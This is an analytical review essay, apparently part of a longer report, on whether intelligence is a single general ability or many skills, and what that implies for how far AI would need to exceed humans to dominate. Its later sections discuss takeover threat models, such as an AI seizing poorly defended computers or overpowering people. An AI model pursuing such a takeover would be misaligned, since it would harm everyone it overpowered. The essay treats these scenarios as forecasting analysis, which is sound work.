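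Every pair of tests has the same correlation, 0.36. Each row of the ten-by-ten correlation table therefore adds up to 1 + 9 × 0.36, or 4.24, and the first component explains 4.24/10 of the variance, or about 42%, which is within the usual human range of 40 to 60%. Yet the chance that all ten tests use any given process is 0.36 to the tenth power, or about one in 27,000. With 10,000 processes, the ten tests probably have none in common. A person who scores high on this general factor has a larger number of good processes rather than a special general ability.

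Thomson's model can also reproduce Spearman's hierarchy. If one test uses 6,400 of the 10,000 processes and another uses 1,600, they would share about 1,024, which gives a correlation of 0.32. This equals 0.8 times 0.4, the square roots of the two tests' shares of the pool, so the correlations follow the same rule as they would with a single common ability.

Some evidence from brain imaging favours this kind of account. *Fractionating Human Intelligence* compared patterns in test scores with patterns of brain activity, and its simulations produced a general factor because mental tasks recruit several brain networks at once. But the psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck objected to such accounts, arguing that some very narrow tests correlate strongly with *g*, although a narrow test should use few processes. They added that scores for repeating digits forwards and backwards often correlate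 only modestly, although the two tasks are obviously similar. Van der Maas and colleagues, who report these objections, doubt that the findings behind them are robust.

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway revised Thomson's theory in 2016. *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* explains that, in their process overlap theory, tests use some general-purpose processes more often than processes specific to one domain, such as language or spatial thinking. So a verbal test and a spatial test mostly overlap in the general-purpose processes. The theory falls between the single-skill and many-skills views, because a few processes matter almost everywhere but do not together form one ability.

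A further explanation is mutualism, the network mentioned earlier in which abilities help one another grow. In the model that van der Maas and others proposed in 2006, each ability *i* has its own limit, *K<sub>i</sub>*, set by genes and environment, and it settles at

*x<sub>i</sub>* = *K<sub>i</sub>* + the sum of *M<sub>ij</sub>x<sub>j</sub>* over all the other abilities,

where *M<sub>ij</sub>* is how much ability *j* helps ability *i*. Take just two abilities, vocabulary and reasoning, each with a limit of 10 and each adding half of its own level to the other. Both settle at 20, because 20 = 10 + 0.5 × 20. If another child has a limit of 16 for vocabulary but still 10 for reasoning, vocabulary settles at 28 and reasoning at 24. The second child is better at reasoning despite having no greater gift for it.

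The links can be much weaker if there are more abilities. With sixteen abilities, independent limits that vary equally, and links of only 0.05, any two abilities still correlate at about 0.51. Raising one ability by 10 points directly adds only half a point to each of the others, and about 1.7 points to each once indirect effects are included. Van der Maas and colleagues consider it an advantage that weak links are enough, because children's progress in one ability often improves the others only a little.

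These explanations all account for the correlations, but they predict different results if someone could improve a brain. Strengthening a common cause would raise scores on every test. Strengthening one of Thomson's processes would raise scores only on the tests that use it, and under mutualism a gain in one ability would spread slowly to the others. Nobody can do this experiment on people, but strokes and injuries do something like the reverse by damaging parts of the brain.

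### Evidence from brain injury

Brain damage can destroy one ability and leave another almost intact. Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005), in *Agrammatic but numerate*, tested three men in their fifties who had severe aphasia, a loss of language, after extensive damage to the left side of the brain. They had to match sentences such as "The man killed the lion" to one of two pictures, where the wrong picture showed the lion killing the man. Guessing would give 50 correct answers out of 100. The men scored between 32 and 49, whether they heard or read the sentences.

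But they could still do arithmetic, including problems with a similar structure. They could tell 59 − 13 from 13 − 59, where swapping the numbers changes the answer just as swapping the man and the lion changes the meaning of the sentence, and they could solve expressions with brackets inside brackets. So grammar and calculation must be at least partly separate in an adult brain. The study can't show that a child could learn arithmetic without language, because all three men had learned it long before they fell ill. One had been a university professor with advanced mathematical skills.

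Arithmetic also consists of separable skills. *The componential nature of arithmetical cognition* describes a patient who was very bad at recalling arithmetical facts but excellent at deriving answers from the facts they knew. Other patients keep the facts and lose the procedures. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation. It is more informative than one case alone, because if patients only ever lost the procedures, the reason might simply be that procedures are harder.

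Reasoning is a harder case for the many-skills view. *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* compares 227 patients with damage to one side of the brain with 165 healthy people on Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a test of completing abstract patterns. Only patients with frontal lobe damage did worse than healthy people, and damage on the right lowered scores more than damage on the left. This suggests that solving many kinds of unfamiliar problems may depend heavily on particular brain regions.

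Frontal damage nevertheless often leaves a patient's IQ unchanged. *Binet's Error* recounts the neuroscientist John Duncan's explanation. IQ tests measure learned knowledge as well as fluid reasoning, and Duncan thinks the frontal lobes mainly set up and monitor the steps needed to solve a problem. He identifies Spearman's *g* with these frontal processes. If he is right, the brain has something like a general problem-solver, but it depends on other parts of the brain for knowledge.

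Language and reasoning are not always as separate as they were in Varley's three patients. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment* describes earlier work in which people with aphasia did poorly on an easier version of Raven's test. They had more trouble with items about relations between shapes than with items that only required them to complete a visual pattern. Language may therefore support some kinds of reasoning even when the task contains no words.

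Protzko and Colom (2021), in *Testing the structure of human cognitive ability*, used lesion evidence to choose among rival explanations. They concluded that damage to one small area of the cortex impairs some abilities and spares the rest. They argued that this counts against mutualism, because abilities that support one another should decline together. In the two-ability example above, an injury that reduced vocabulary from 20 to 0 would also reduce reasoning from 20 to 10, if the links were still active. A defender of mutualism could reply that abilities help one another mainly while they are growing, and that an adult doesn't unlearn how to reason when the help stops.

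Protzko and Colom found that models with a common cause fit the lesion evidence, as does one version of Thomson's theory. Local damage is compatible with a general cause. If a thousand computers differed in processor speed, the faster ones would do better at every task, so a general factor would appear in their scores. But if one computer's sound card broke, that computer would lose only its sound. Lesions therefore show that the mind has separable parts, but not that people's abilities in those parts vary independently.

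### Savants, high scorers and experts

A person can reach a very high level in some fields despite low general ability. People who do this are called savants, and their one outstanding skill is often in music, drawing or calendar calculation. Milder exceptions are unsurprising even if *g* is real because, as Spearman pointed out, a correlation is only a tendency. He remarked that the best musician at his preparatory school was far from the top intellectually. If music and French correlate at 0.57 and scores follow the usual bell curve, about one in twelve pupils who are two standard deviations above average in music will be below average in French.

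Several researchers have also found that mental tests correlate less strongly among high scorers than among low scorers, which is called Spearman's law of diminishing returns. By 1904, Spearman had noticed a similar pattern in school marks, which correlated less across subjects at Columbia University than at his school. He blamed specialisation, since students put their effort into the subjects that served their main purpose. Tests that are too easy for able people can also produce the pattern, because they don't separate the good from the very good. But if the pattern is real, abilities are somewhat less correlated towards the top of the human range, which is the part that matters most for AI beyond human level.

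The psychologist Howard Gardner went much further in 1983, proposing that people have several distinct intelligences, including linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial and musical ones. His theory is popular with teachers, but tests of verbal, mathematical and spatial ability consistently correlate positively, and they would not if these intelligences were independent. Even music correlated with every school subject in Spearman's table, at between 0.51 and 0.63. If Gardner's claim is only that people have different strengths, Carroll's hierarchy already allows for that.

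The lack of far transfer that Gobet and Sala found in training studies gives the many-skills view better support. It would also count against Thomson's theory if training improved the processes that tests share. In the example, improving all 3,600 processes behind one test should make every other test gain about 36% as much. But training may mostly teach people tricks that work only on the task they practise. Zero transfer would also occur if *g* were a fixed property of the brain that practice cannot change. So the result shows that people cannot raise their general ability in these ways, but it does not rule out that general ability exists.

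Research on experts helps explain why skill is so narrow. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* attributes expertise to mental representations of a particular domain, which let an expert see at once what matters. An experienced firefighter recognises a typical garage fire and knows what to do, while a novice has to reason through the options and often still gets it wrong. In an unfamiliar situation, the firefighter imagines how different actions would turn out, which also depends on knowing about fires and rescue harnesses. None of this knowledge would help in judging livestock or forecasting the weather.

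People need feedback as well as experience to build such representations. The review cites a survey of professions by James Shanteau, which lists chess masters, weather forecasters and livestock judges among the experts who perform well, and stock brokers, parole officers, clinical psychologists and intelligence analysts among those who perform badly. Weather forecasters repeat the same task and soon find out whether they were right, while intelligence analysts may never find out.

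The same review describes an exception. In a forecasting tournament run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, the best participants, known as superforecasters, predicted political events more accurately than professional analysts with access to classified information. The questions ranged from North Korean missiles to Greece's membership of the EU, and the superforecasters had no special expertise in most of these subjects. At the end of the first year their error score was 0.25, compared with 0.37 for other participants, on a scale where random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 0. They were also more accurate about events 300 days away than the others were about events 100 days away. The skill of breaking a question into parts and weighing the evidence evidently carried over from one subject to another. But the tournament tested only forecasting, so it doesn't show that the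 same people would be unusually good at engineering or negotiation.

### Differences among people who share a brain design

All of the evidence about *g* comes from comparing people. If everyone had the same abilities, test scores would not vary and there would be no general factor, although people could still do everything they do now. According to *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS*, the theory of general intelligence treats a factor found in differences between people as something at work inside each person. This inference needs separate evidence. Van der Maas and colleagues warn that a general factor in test scores does not imply a single intelligence module in the brain.

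Generalising from people to machines is a larger step still, because correlations between people's abilities may depend on what people share. Their brains are built to nearly the same plan, they grow up over similar periods, and most of them learn to talk, recognise faces and find their way around. Similarly, among a thousand cars of the same model, those with worn engines accelerate more slowly and pull lighter loads, so the two abilities correlate positively. Yet a sports car accelerates much faster than a tractor, which can pull far more. Someone who had studied only the thousand cars would have found a real general factor, but would be wrong to expect any vehicle that accelerated faster than all of them to pull heavier loads too.

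A different design could also link abilities more tightly than the human brain does. Human *g* therefore doesn't show whether an AI that became much better at mathematics would become better at persuasion as well.

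## Did humans come to dominate other animals through one general ability?

Humans are the only known species whose minds gave it power over all the others, so both sides of the debate about AI appeal to the human case. The argument for a small gap between human-level AI and AI that could dominate the world has four steps:

1. Humans and chimpanzees have similar brains and a fairly recent common ancestor.
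2. Humans nevertheless dominate chimpanzees completely.
3. They do so because they have more of one general ability.
4. A modest gain in general ability beyond the human level could therefore give AI a similar advantage over people.

Nobody disputes the second step. Yudkowsky and Soares defend the third in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Peregrine falcons dive at 240 miles per hour and sperm whales descend miles below the surface, yet people have flown faster and dived deeper in machines. Humans' distant ancestors rarely had to make anything more complicated than a spear, so people can't have inherited an instinct for building aircraft. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that humans are unusually versatile learners.

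That is a good argument against explaining human engineering by inborn engineering skills. But nobody could build a jet or a submarine alone and from nothing, so the example doesn't show how much of the versatility comes from each person's own mind and how much from knowledge passed on by others.

### How different are the brains?

Humans and chimpanzees last shared an ancestor about 6 million years ago, roughly 1% of the time that animals have existed. Human brains are about three times as large as those of the great apes. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and others found a similar ratio in the number of neurons, with about 86 billion in a human brain and an estimated 28 billion in a chimpanzee's. In the cerebral cortex, the outer layer that does much of the brain's planning and reasoning, humans have about 16 billion neurons and chimpanzees have 6 or 7 billion.

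Brain size can't be the whole explanation for human dominance, since an African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, more than a human has. Most of the elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, which helps control movement, and only about 6 billion are in the cortex. But humans don't have the most cortical neurons either. By one estimate, the long-finned pilot whale has 37 billion.

The comparison with chimpanzees is more informative because the two brains are alike in layout. The essay *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* suggests that human brains differ from those of other primates mainly in scale, and not in the relative sizes of their regions. If so, the first step of the argument is sound, and the threefold difference in size is small by the standards of computing, at about half an order of magnitude. Effective compute grows that much in a year at the pace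 Davidson assumed in his simplest calculation. But nobody has shown that tripling the size of a brain is comparable to tripling an AI's effective compute.

AI Impacts considers a version of the argument based on brain size alone. People with larger brains tend to score somewhat higher on intelligence tests, and differences within the human range seem to matter a great deal for some achievements, such as new theories in physics, so much larger artificial brains might be far better at such things. AI Impacts replies that if extra hardware brings outsized gains, developers will already be using enormous amounts of it by the time AI reaches any given level. This is a reason to doubt a sudden jump, but it doesn't tell us how much AI would improve if developers tripled the hardware again.

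### What apes and young children can do

If humans simply had more general ability than apes, they should be better at every kind of mental task, and by a similar margin. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested this on 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. They chose children who could already talk but were years away from school, to limit the effect of education. Each participant spent three to five hours on 16 tasks, ten about the physical world and six about other individuals. These are the percentages of correct responses, overall and on some of the tasks:

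| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| Judging quantities after an addition | 64 | 69 | 61 |
| Finding a reward from the noise it makes | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| All social tasks | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Solving a problem after watching a demonstration | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Working out what someone was trying to do | 85 | 59 | 56 |
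| Pointing to get a hidden reward | 72 | 74 | 73 |

The children were no better than the chimpanzees at the physical tasks overall, but about twice as good at the social ones. The largest difference was in learning from a demonstration. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans evolved special skills for learning from and communicating with others, which children use to learn everything else. They call this the cultural intelligence hypothesis.

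The results don't fit this explanation perfectly. Children also did better on three physical tasks that required working out a hidden cause, such as what made a noise, before acting. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that the distinctively human ability might therefore be understanding unseen causes in general, with other people's intentions as a special case. They also chose social tasks that matter for taking part in human culture, and different tests could have given a different result.

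The ages of the children and chimpanzees are a bigger problem for ruling out a difference in general ability. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, so the children had matched much older animals at the physical tasks, and human brains take many years to mature. Adults would easily beat chimpanzees at most such tasks, but they have had decades of teaching, and no test of adults could separate the effects of that teaching from those of a better brain. The study is good evidence that social learning gives humans an early advantage, but weaker evidence that nothing else does.

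### General intelligence in other primates

Studies of animals offer another way to check the third step. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) reviews attempts to find a general factor in animals' test scores like the one in people's. In mice, such a factor typically explains 30 to 40% of the variation between individuals. The evidence from apes is mixed. A reanalysis of the scores from Herrmann's study found no general factor in the chimpanzees, but it found none in the children either, so the tests may have been poor at detecting one. Hopkins and colleagues later gave slightly modified versions of 13 of the tasks to 99 other chimpanzees and did find a general factor. The result held up when they retested 86 of the animals two years later.

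Comparisons between species are more relevant to AI than comparisons between people, because primate species differ more like different car models than like the thousand cars of one model in the earlier example. Deaner and colleagues combined results from 24 groups of primates on nine kinds of task and found that a single overall score correctly predicted 85% of the species' rankings. The score correlated strongly with brain size. Reader and colleagues used records of behaviour from 62 species, including how often the animals invented something, used tools, learned from others or deceived them, and found that one factor explained 65% of the variation between species.

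Primates with larger brains tend to be better at many different things, which favours the single-skill view. But when researchers analyse individuals from several species together, they often find no general factor linking performance across tasks. Burkart and colleagues suspect that these studies included too few animals, or species too similar in general ability, to detect one. They conclude that general intelligence probably exists in other animals, alongside specialised abilities. Hyenas, for example, rival many monkeys at social problems but show no sign of being especially clever at anything else.

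Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, object that correlated scores don't show how a mind works or how it evolved, which is also true of human *g*. A forecaster who only wants to know whether abilities tend to rise together across brains can still learn something from the correlation, whatever causes it. But none of the comparisons between species included humans, so they can't establish whether humans came to dominate other animals by continuing the same trend or by doing something new.

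### Knowledge that accumulates

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and others think that humans became powerful in a new way, mainly by building up knowledge over many generations. In their view, no individual is clever enough to recreate more than a small part of this knowledge. Burkart and colleagues describe this as humans evolving into a "cultural niche" more than a "cognitive niche".

Henrich's examples include European explorers who starved in places where local people lived well. In 1861, Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food at Cooper Creek in the Australian desert. They tried to live on nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people ate. The explorers had brains as large as anyone's, but they didn't know how to prepare the fern to remove its toxin, and both died. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

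The timing also supports this account. People with brains like ours lived for well over 100,000 years before anyone farmed, and for most of that time they were fairly rare. Yudkowsky accepts that natural selection may have changed human minds in the last few thousand years, but brains are unlikely to have improved as much as technology did.

Accumulation can also explain how a small difference in minds could produce such a large difference in power. Suppose two species are equally inventive. Each generation discovers a fixed amount from scratch and builds on the knowledge it inherits, increasing it by 2%. The first species passes on 97% of its knowledge to the next generation, and the second passes on 99%.

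The first species loses 3% and adds 2%, a net loss of 1% per generation. Its knowledge stops growing at 100 times what one generation can discover from scratch, because the 1% loss then cancels out each generation's discoveries. The second species gains a net 1% per generation, so its knowledge never stops growing. After 1,000 generations, or about 25,000 years, it has about two million times what one generation can discover from scratch. The numbers are invented, but any model of this kind has a threshold above which knowledge keeps growing, and a slight improvement in copying can move a species past it.

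Culture needs minds that can sustain it, which is the best reply to people who cite culture as proof that small cognitive differences don't matter. Chimpanzees have had just as long as humans to build telescopes, but they haven't built any. Burkart and colleagues argue that social learning and general intelligence probably evolved together. Brains use a lot of energy and mature slowly, so a larger one benefits an animal only if the animal reliably uses it to gain useful skills, and learning from others makes that more likely.

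The cultural account therefore weakens the third step of the argument, because the crucial change may have been in learning from others, with general reasoning improving at the same time or later. It leaves much of the fourth step intact, because a small cognitive change would still have led to overwhelming power.

### Would AI make the same jump?

AI Impacts doubts that we can learn much about AI from humans' jump in ability, because evolution was selecting for surviving and getting along with others in the short term, not for the things humans are now so good at. It is unclear that humans were much better at this than earlier hominids, their extinct relatives. An engineer who had been trying from the start to produce toolmakers and scientists could probably have made an animal with a chimpanzee-sized brain that was only somewhat worse than humans at human activities. The path from there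 to humans might have been gradual.

Yudkowsky has restated a similar argument of Christiano's using aircraft as an analogy. Natural selection was not selecting for fast flight as such, so it produced something like a jet engine without producing slower aircraft first. Companies make money from slow aircraft, so they will build propeller planes before jets. Yudkowsky accepted a weak version of this in 2021, calling the language model GPT-3 a paper aeroplane, but he doubted that the propeller planes would transform the world economy before somebody built a jet. Companies have since sold many generations of AI that fell short of people in important ways, which is consistent with the argument.

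The AI researcher Richard Ngo discussed the comparison with chimpanzees in a long written exchange with Yudkowsky that year. He attributed the human advantage to bigger brains, a rich culture to grow up in, and several small adaptations that make people better at cultural learning, such as infants' attention to language and their urge to imitate. He argued that chimpanzees have fairly general intelligence but don't apply it to the skills that modern economies reward, and that if they had the same adaptations and upbringing as people, they could do a range of jobs, mostly manual ones.

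Ngo went further and imagined a species with only a chimpanzee's general intelligence, but as well adapted to abstract reasoning as chimpanzees are to living in forests. He claimed that it would be superhuman at scientific research. Yudkowsky found this hard to picture. He thought the abilities people needed to invent aqueducts carry over to many other things, and that specialised training could not easily make up for a lack of them. Their disagreement is close to the one between the many-skills and single-skill views, and the history of chimpanzees can't resolve it because the species Ngo imagined doesn't exist.

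Ngo also pointed out that AI systems learn from human language and culture from the start, so later systems can't gain a large advantage by acquiring culture for the first time, as humans did. This seems right about that particular advantage, since language models already train on much of what people have written.

Yudkowsky replied that there may be other thresholds. People can't enlarge their brains or join them together, whereas developers can run more and more of an AI. He thought human history was reason to expect some odd thresholds in the history of AI too, even if nobody can name them in advance. Carl Shulman, who commented on the exchange, suggested reliability as one candidate. If an AI gets each step of a task right 99% of the time, it completes a 100-step task without error about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time. A small gain in reliability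 could therefore make long projects in engineering, management or strategy possible.

Ngo gave a general reason to expect few sharp thresholds in AI's effects. Like AI Impacts, he expected people to fill in for whatever an AI can't yet do, so that each improvement adds only a little. Early humans had no such help, and culture was a sharp threshold for them because they had nobody to learn it from. If another intelligent species had already had a culture, humans could have learned from it, and their rise would have been more gradual.

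Yudkowsky partly agreed, saying that something like this was why he expected AI to have little effect on economic output until it was powerful enough to bypass the human economy entirely. Before then, people would combine their own work with the one thing an AI did better and keep the profits, rather than attempt wholly new things that required many abilities people lacked. He accepted that people make the early gains more gradual, but his answer implies that this ends once AI no longer needs them. Ngo's point is therefore a good reason to expect a gradual rise in what people can do with AI, but a weaker reason to expect the same of what AI can do without them.

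### How much can one case show?

The human case shows that a species can come to dominate others without being vastly better at every separate ability. Human two-year-olds do about as well as chimpanzees on many physical problems, and the adult human brain is an enlarged version of a common primate design. The difference was still enough for humans to dominate after they had accumulated knowledge for long enough.

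Humans' rise over other animals is much less informative about how far AI would have to go beyond the human level. To judge that, we would need to compare humans with a somewhat more capable species, and none exists. AI Impacts notes that humans reached their present level without quickly advancing far beyond it, which might suggest that further gains are difficult. But it adds that people usually attribute this to limited hardware, and developers can give an AI far more energy and space than a human brain has.

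No one can tell which difference between humans and other animals led humans to dominate. Humans have larger brains than chimpanzees, learn better from others, speak, walk upright and have nimbler hands. To separate the effects of these traits, researchers would need several dominant species that had some of them and not others.

Evolution changes brains slowly, which helps explain the small distance between humans and their nearest relatives. The first species to cross any threshold for building a civilisation is likely to be only just past it, with close relatives just short of it. This would be true whether the threshold depended on one general ability, a knack for imitation or a combination of ten skills.

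Finally, chimpanzees couldn't study human tools, copy them or agree to restrict them while humans were still weak. People can do all of these things with AI, so an AI might need a larger lead over people than early humans needed over other apes.

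## Is there one method behind intelligence, or many separate pieces?

An engineer can't learn how to build a mind from the correlations between abilities in people or primates. The engineer needs to know how much there is to discover. If one general method of learning and reasoning produces most abilities, whoever finds it gets those abilities at about the same time, but if competence is mostly a large stock of separate knowledge and tools, somebody has to make or collect each part.

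Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in a long series of blog posts in late 2008 and again in person in 2011. Their exchange fills most of a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for a single AI going from unremarkable to far more capable than everything else within weeks or even hours.

### The company that would take over the world

Hanson began by imagining a company called UberTool, whose tools are each useful for improving the others. The company plans to keep its improvements to itself, use each generation of tools to build the next, and emerge only when its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of success.

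The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to create a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have done much better even if he had travelled forward in time to see modern software. He argued that most tools also need "thousands of small insights", which build up slowly among many makers and users.

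Yudkowsky replied that human brains did take over the world, so the investor should ask what those brains had that Engelbart lacked. He answered that earlier successes helped produce later ones, and that a competitor's output quickly became an input to its own further improvement.

Yudkowsky guessed that about ten insights separated the AI of the time from AI that would surpass people, and said it might be only one or two. Hanson thought that the sizes of insights roughly follow a power law, with many small ones and a few large ones, and that powerful new ideas about a system's overall design are rare. In his view, a mind's strength comes mostly from its content, meaning what it has learned or inherited. He said the rest of humanity would outcompete a group of people with better-designed brains who were left alone in a forest. Yudkowsky answered that humans had outcompeted species with a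 head start of millions of years because humans had the better design.

Yudkowsky accepted that a machine could beat people at one narrow task, as the chess computer Deep Blue had. But he didn't think anyone could build a machine whose only skill was doing biology research about as well as people do. That would be like having an economy that could manufacture toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs.

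### From the number of pieces to the size of the gap

Hanson listed conditions under which the best competitor ends up far ahead of the others. One is what he called lumpy design, where quality depends on a few crucial choices rather than many small ones.

Suppose a complete mind is worth 100 points and two projects each have an even chance of finding any given piece of it. If there are four pieces worth 25 points each, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 35 points. If there are 10,000 pieces worth a hundredth of a point each, the standard deviation is about 0.7 points. Luck can therefore put one project far ahead when there are a few large pieces, but only slightly ahead when there are many small ones.

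The calculation assumes that the projects are equally good at finding pieces. If one project found 60% of the pieces and its rival found 50%, the first would lead by about 10 percentage points no matter how many pieces there were. So someone who expects many small pieces can still expect one project to dominate if that project is better at research in general.

Sharing also reduces the leader's advantage. Hanson's list includes leaks of information, shared standards and firms' need for one another's products. He noted that our form of life seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth, while farming and industry benefited many groups at once. He thought the main reason for the difference was that information had come to leak much more easily. Yudkowsky agreed that all of these factors matter, but pointed out that some resources can't be shared, because the first AI to take over the internet's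 poorly defended computers could then defend them against other AIs.

The two positions imply different gaps between human-level AI and AI that could dominate the world. If Yudkowsky is right, one discovery raises most of an AI's abilities together, before the rest of the world has changed much. In the earlier example with four abilities, the AI would need about 50 more points on each, and the threshold would still be 150 when it got there. If Hanson is right, the scores rise separately and rivals obtain most of the same improvements, so the threshold rises too, and an AI could score 300 and still be unable to dominate.

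Hanson thought that an economy of intelligent machines would grow very quickly, but that the whole economy would improve together.

### Would a simple method mean a sudden jump?

AI Impacts examines a related argument, which it calls "one algorithm". If a technology is simple, people may discover it in one or two steps, and if it is also valuable, each step brings a huge gain. There are some reasons to think intelligence is like this. Evolution found it relatively quickly. Go might require most of the mental moves needed for a large class of intellectual work, once a system can also find its way around many different contexts. Deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks, may already be the method and need only adjustment and better hardware.

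The third reason leads to a different conclusion from the other two. If researchers already have the method, they mostly need enough hardware to run it, and hardware usually improves gradually. So a simple method makes a jump likely only if nobody has found it yet.

AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things, yet large jumps in technology are rare. Anyone who thinks that intelligence is simpler than all those inventions needs a strong reason, and AI Impacts knows of none. It would find the argument compelling if such a reason emerged and very simple innovations turned out to cause jumps more often than its search of past technologies suggests.

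This is a good objection to expecting a jump. It is less relevant to whether an AI's abilities would rise together, because a single method that improved a little every month could still raise all of them at the same time.

### Many services and no single mind

Both men usually pictured advanced AI as something like a mind. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposed that general intelligence could instead consist of many services, each performing a task such as translating a document or designing a machine. One of these services would develop new ones. If a customer needed something that no existing system could do, this service would build one that could. The whole collection could then be as general as a person, although no single system in it would be.

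In people, learning and competence go together, since the person who learns to drive is the one who can then do it. Drexler argues that AI can separate them. A fleet of self-driving cars can send its driving data to one central training process, which then improves every car.

Drexler's view resembles Hanson's in spreading competence across many systems, but he expected AI to automate AI research and so speed up its own progress, perhaps without limit. Unlike Yudkowsky's foom, in which one agent improves itself, this improvement would happen across a large network of tools under human direction. Anyone who later built a self-modifying agent would probably do so after superintelligent services already existed. The agent would have to overpower people equipped with those services, so the gap between human-level AI and AI that could dominate the world would be larger. But Drexler warned that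 the services could also help malicious people or make a dangerous agent easier to build.

Forecasting is a small test of whether specialised systems beat general ones. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI now equals or beats the best human forecasters on traditional forecasting questions. The leading systems are usually specialised ones from start-ups, but general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind. Specialisation helps here, as Drexler would expect, but the lead is short. Many services can also run on the same general model, and improving that model then improves them all.

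### The argument over AlphaGo Zero

In 2017 Google DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that reached superhuman strength at Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games. Yudkowsky took this as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. He had understood Hanson to argue that accumulated human knowledge would prevent AI from improving quickly in many fields at once. People had spent centuries developing Go tactics and teaching them to children, yet AlphaGo Zero used none of them and played better than its predecessors.

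Hanson answered that computer science already had many simple, general tools that outperform people at scattered tasks. Computers have long been superhuman at sorting lists, for example, and linear regression makes superhuman predictions in many fields. AlphaGo Zero added one more such tool. But programmers solve most problems with complicated combinations of tools, and they spend most of their effort managing the complications. He doubted that any last simple tool would let its inventors beat the rest of the world at tasks as varied as those in the whole economy.

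A reader of the exchange defended this view by comparing the mind to a toolbox. No toolbox contains a special tool for building wardrobes or chests of drawers, but someone with enough ordinary tools can build both. General ability could likewise come from many specialised parts that each help with many tasks. The fact that evolution never gave the brain a separate part for chemistry therefore doesn't show that the brain has one general mechanism.

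AlphaGo Zero doesn't fully support either position. Developers can use the same method to train programs for other games, but the finished program played only Go, so they still had to apply the method separately to each skill. Go has fixed rules, a clear winner and no hidden information, which makes it unusually easy to learn from self-play. When DeepMind later built a program for StarCraft II, a video game where players can't see everything their opponents do, it first trained the program on human games.

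Another reader suggested that a better test than any single program would be whether AI systems kept becoming more capable over many years without becoming more complex.

### How the predictions turned out

A 2023 retrospective published on LessWrong assessed, for each prediction in the debate, which man's followers would have been more surprised by the next fifteen years.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Verdict in 2023 |
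|---|---|---|---|
| Can programmers build AI by entering facts by hand? | Almost certainly not | A promising approach | Yudkowsky |
| Will AI or a simulated human brain come first? | AI | A simulated brain, by a narrow margin | Yudkowsky |
| Can one AI easily use what another has learned? | No | Yes, as designs become standard | Hanson |
| Will better methods spread between projects? | Mostly not | Yes | Hanson |
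| Does progress depend on huge computing power? | Much less than on good algorithms | To a large extent | Hanson |
| Does AI need the knowledge people have built up? | It can skip much of it | Yes | Unclear |
| Will a few deep insights be enough? | Yes, about ten | No | Depends on the interpretation |

The first question was about Cyc, a huge database of facts about the world that its creators wrote in a logical code. Yudkowsky proposed replacing all the English words in a program with meaningless ones and seeing what it could still do. Deep Blue would play chess just as well, but Cyc would know almost nothing about the world. By 2011 Hanson had conceded that Cyc might have too little information or the wrong kind.

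Yudkowsky's clearest mistake was about computing power. He estimated that a roughly human-level mind could run on a desktop computer from 2008, and perhaps on one from 1996. The recent boom in AI began in 2012 with AlexNet, an image-recognition network that was unusually large because its makers ran it on graphics chips. Over the next eight years, the computing power used to train leading systems doubled about every six months, for a 65,000-fold increase.

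Some readers thought this verdict was too harsh. They argued that researchers in 2008 would still have had to invent the algorithms if someone had sent them modern chips, but might have gotten a long way on old hardware if someone had sent them the right papers. A laptop can also run a small language model that has already been trained. But such models are much weaker than the best ones, which have taken enormous computing power to train. Yudkowsky has suggested that researchers use so much of it because they aren't clever enough to manage with less, which may be true but is hard to test.

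Readers also disputed the verdict on sharing. Hanson had expected AI designs to become more alike, as car designs did after early experiments with steam, and most leading systems now use the transformer. Engineers can adapt a language model to handle images, and can sometimes merge two networks by averaging their internal numbers. But averaging usually works only if the networks shared the early part of their training, and developers still train most large models from scratch. Methods have therefore spread more easily than learned content. This still supports much of Hanson's case, because a rival that learns a method can train its own system.

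The retrospective put Hanson slightly ahead overall. Other people who reread the debate thought Yudkowsky had done better, and some doubted that predictions this vague could be scored.

### What language models show

Large language models are the strongest evidence for each side. In their basic training they only predict the next piece of text, yet they learn to translate, write programs and answer questions about medicine. Nobody had to design a separate part for each skill. In 2021 Yudkowsky said that GPT-3 was simpler in design and more general than even he had argued such systems would be, and much further from what Hanson expected. He recalled telling Hanson that people can design cars without having a part of the brain for car design. The retrospective found no record of this argument in the collected debate, although Yudkowsky did make similar ones. The outcome therefore fits his general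 view but doesn't clearly confirm a prediction he made at the time.

But the models learn from a large share of everything people have written, which is content in Hanson's sense. Developers also have to decide how much of that text should be computer code and how much should be in languages other than English. Google's report on its model PaLM 2 lists 18 people who worked on data, more than it lists for the model's design. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, attributed GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3 to many small changes rather than a single large one. One reader replied that the first system to reach a new level is often full of improvised fixes that later versions don't need.

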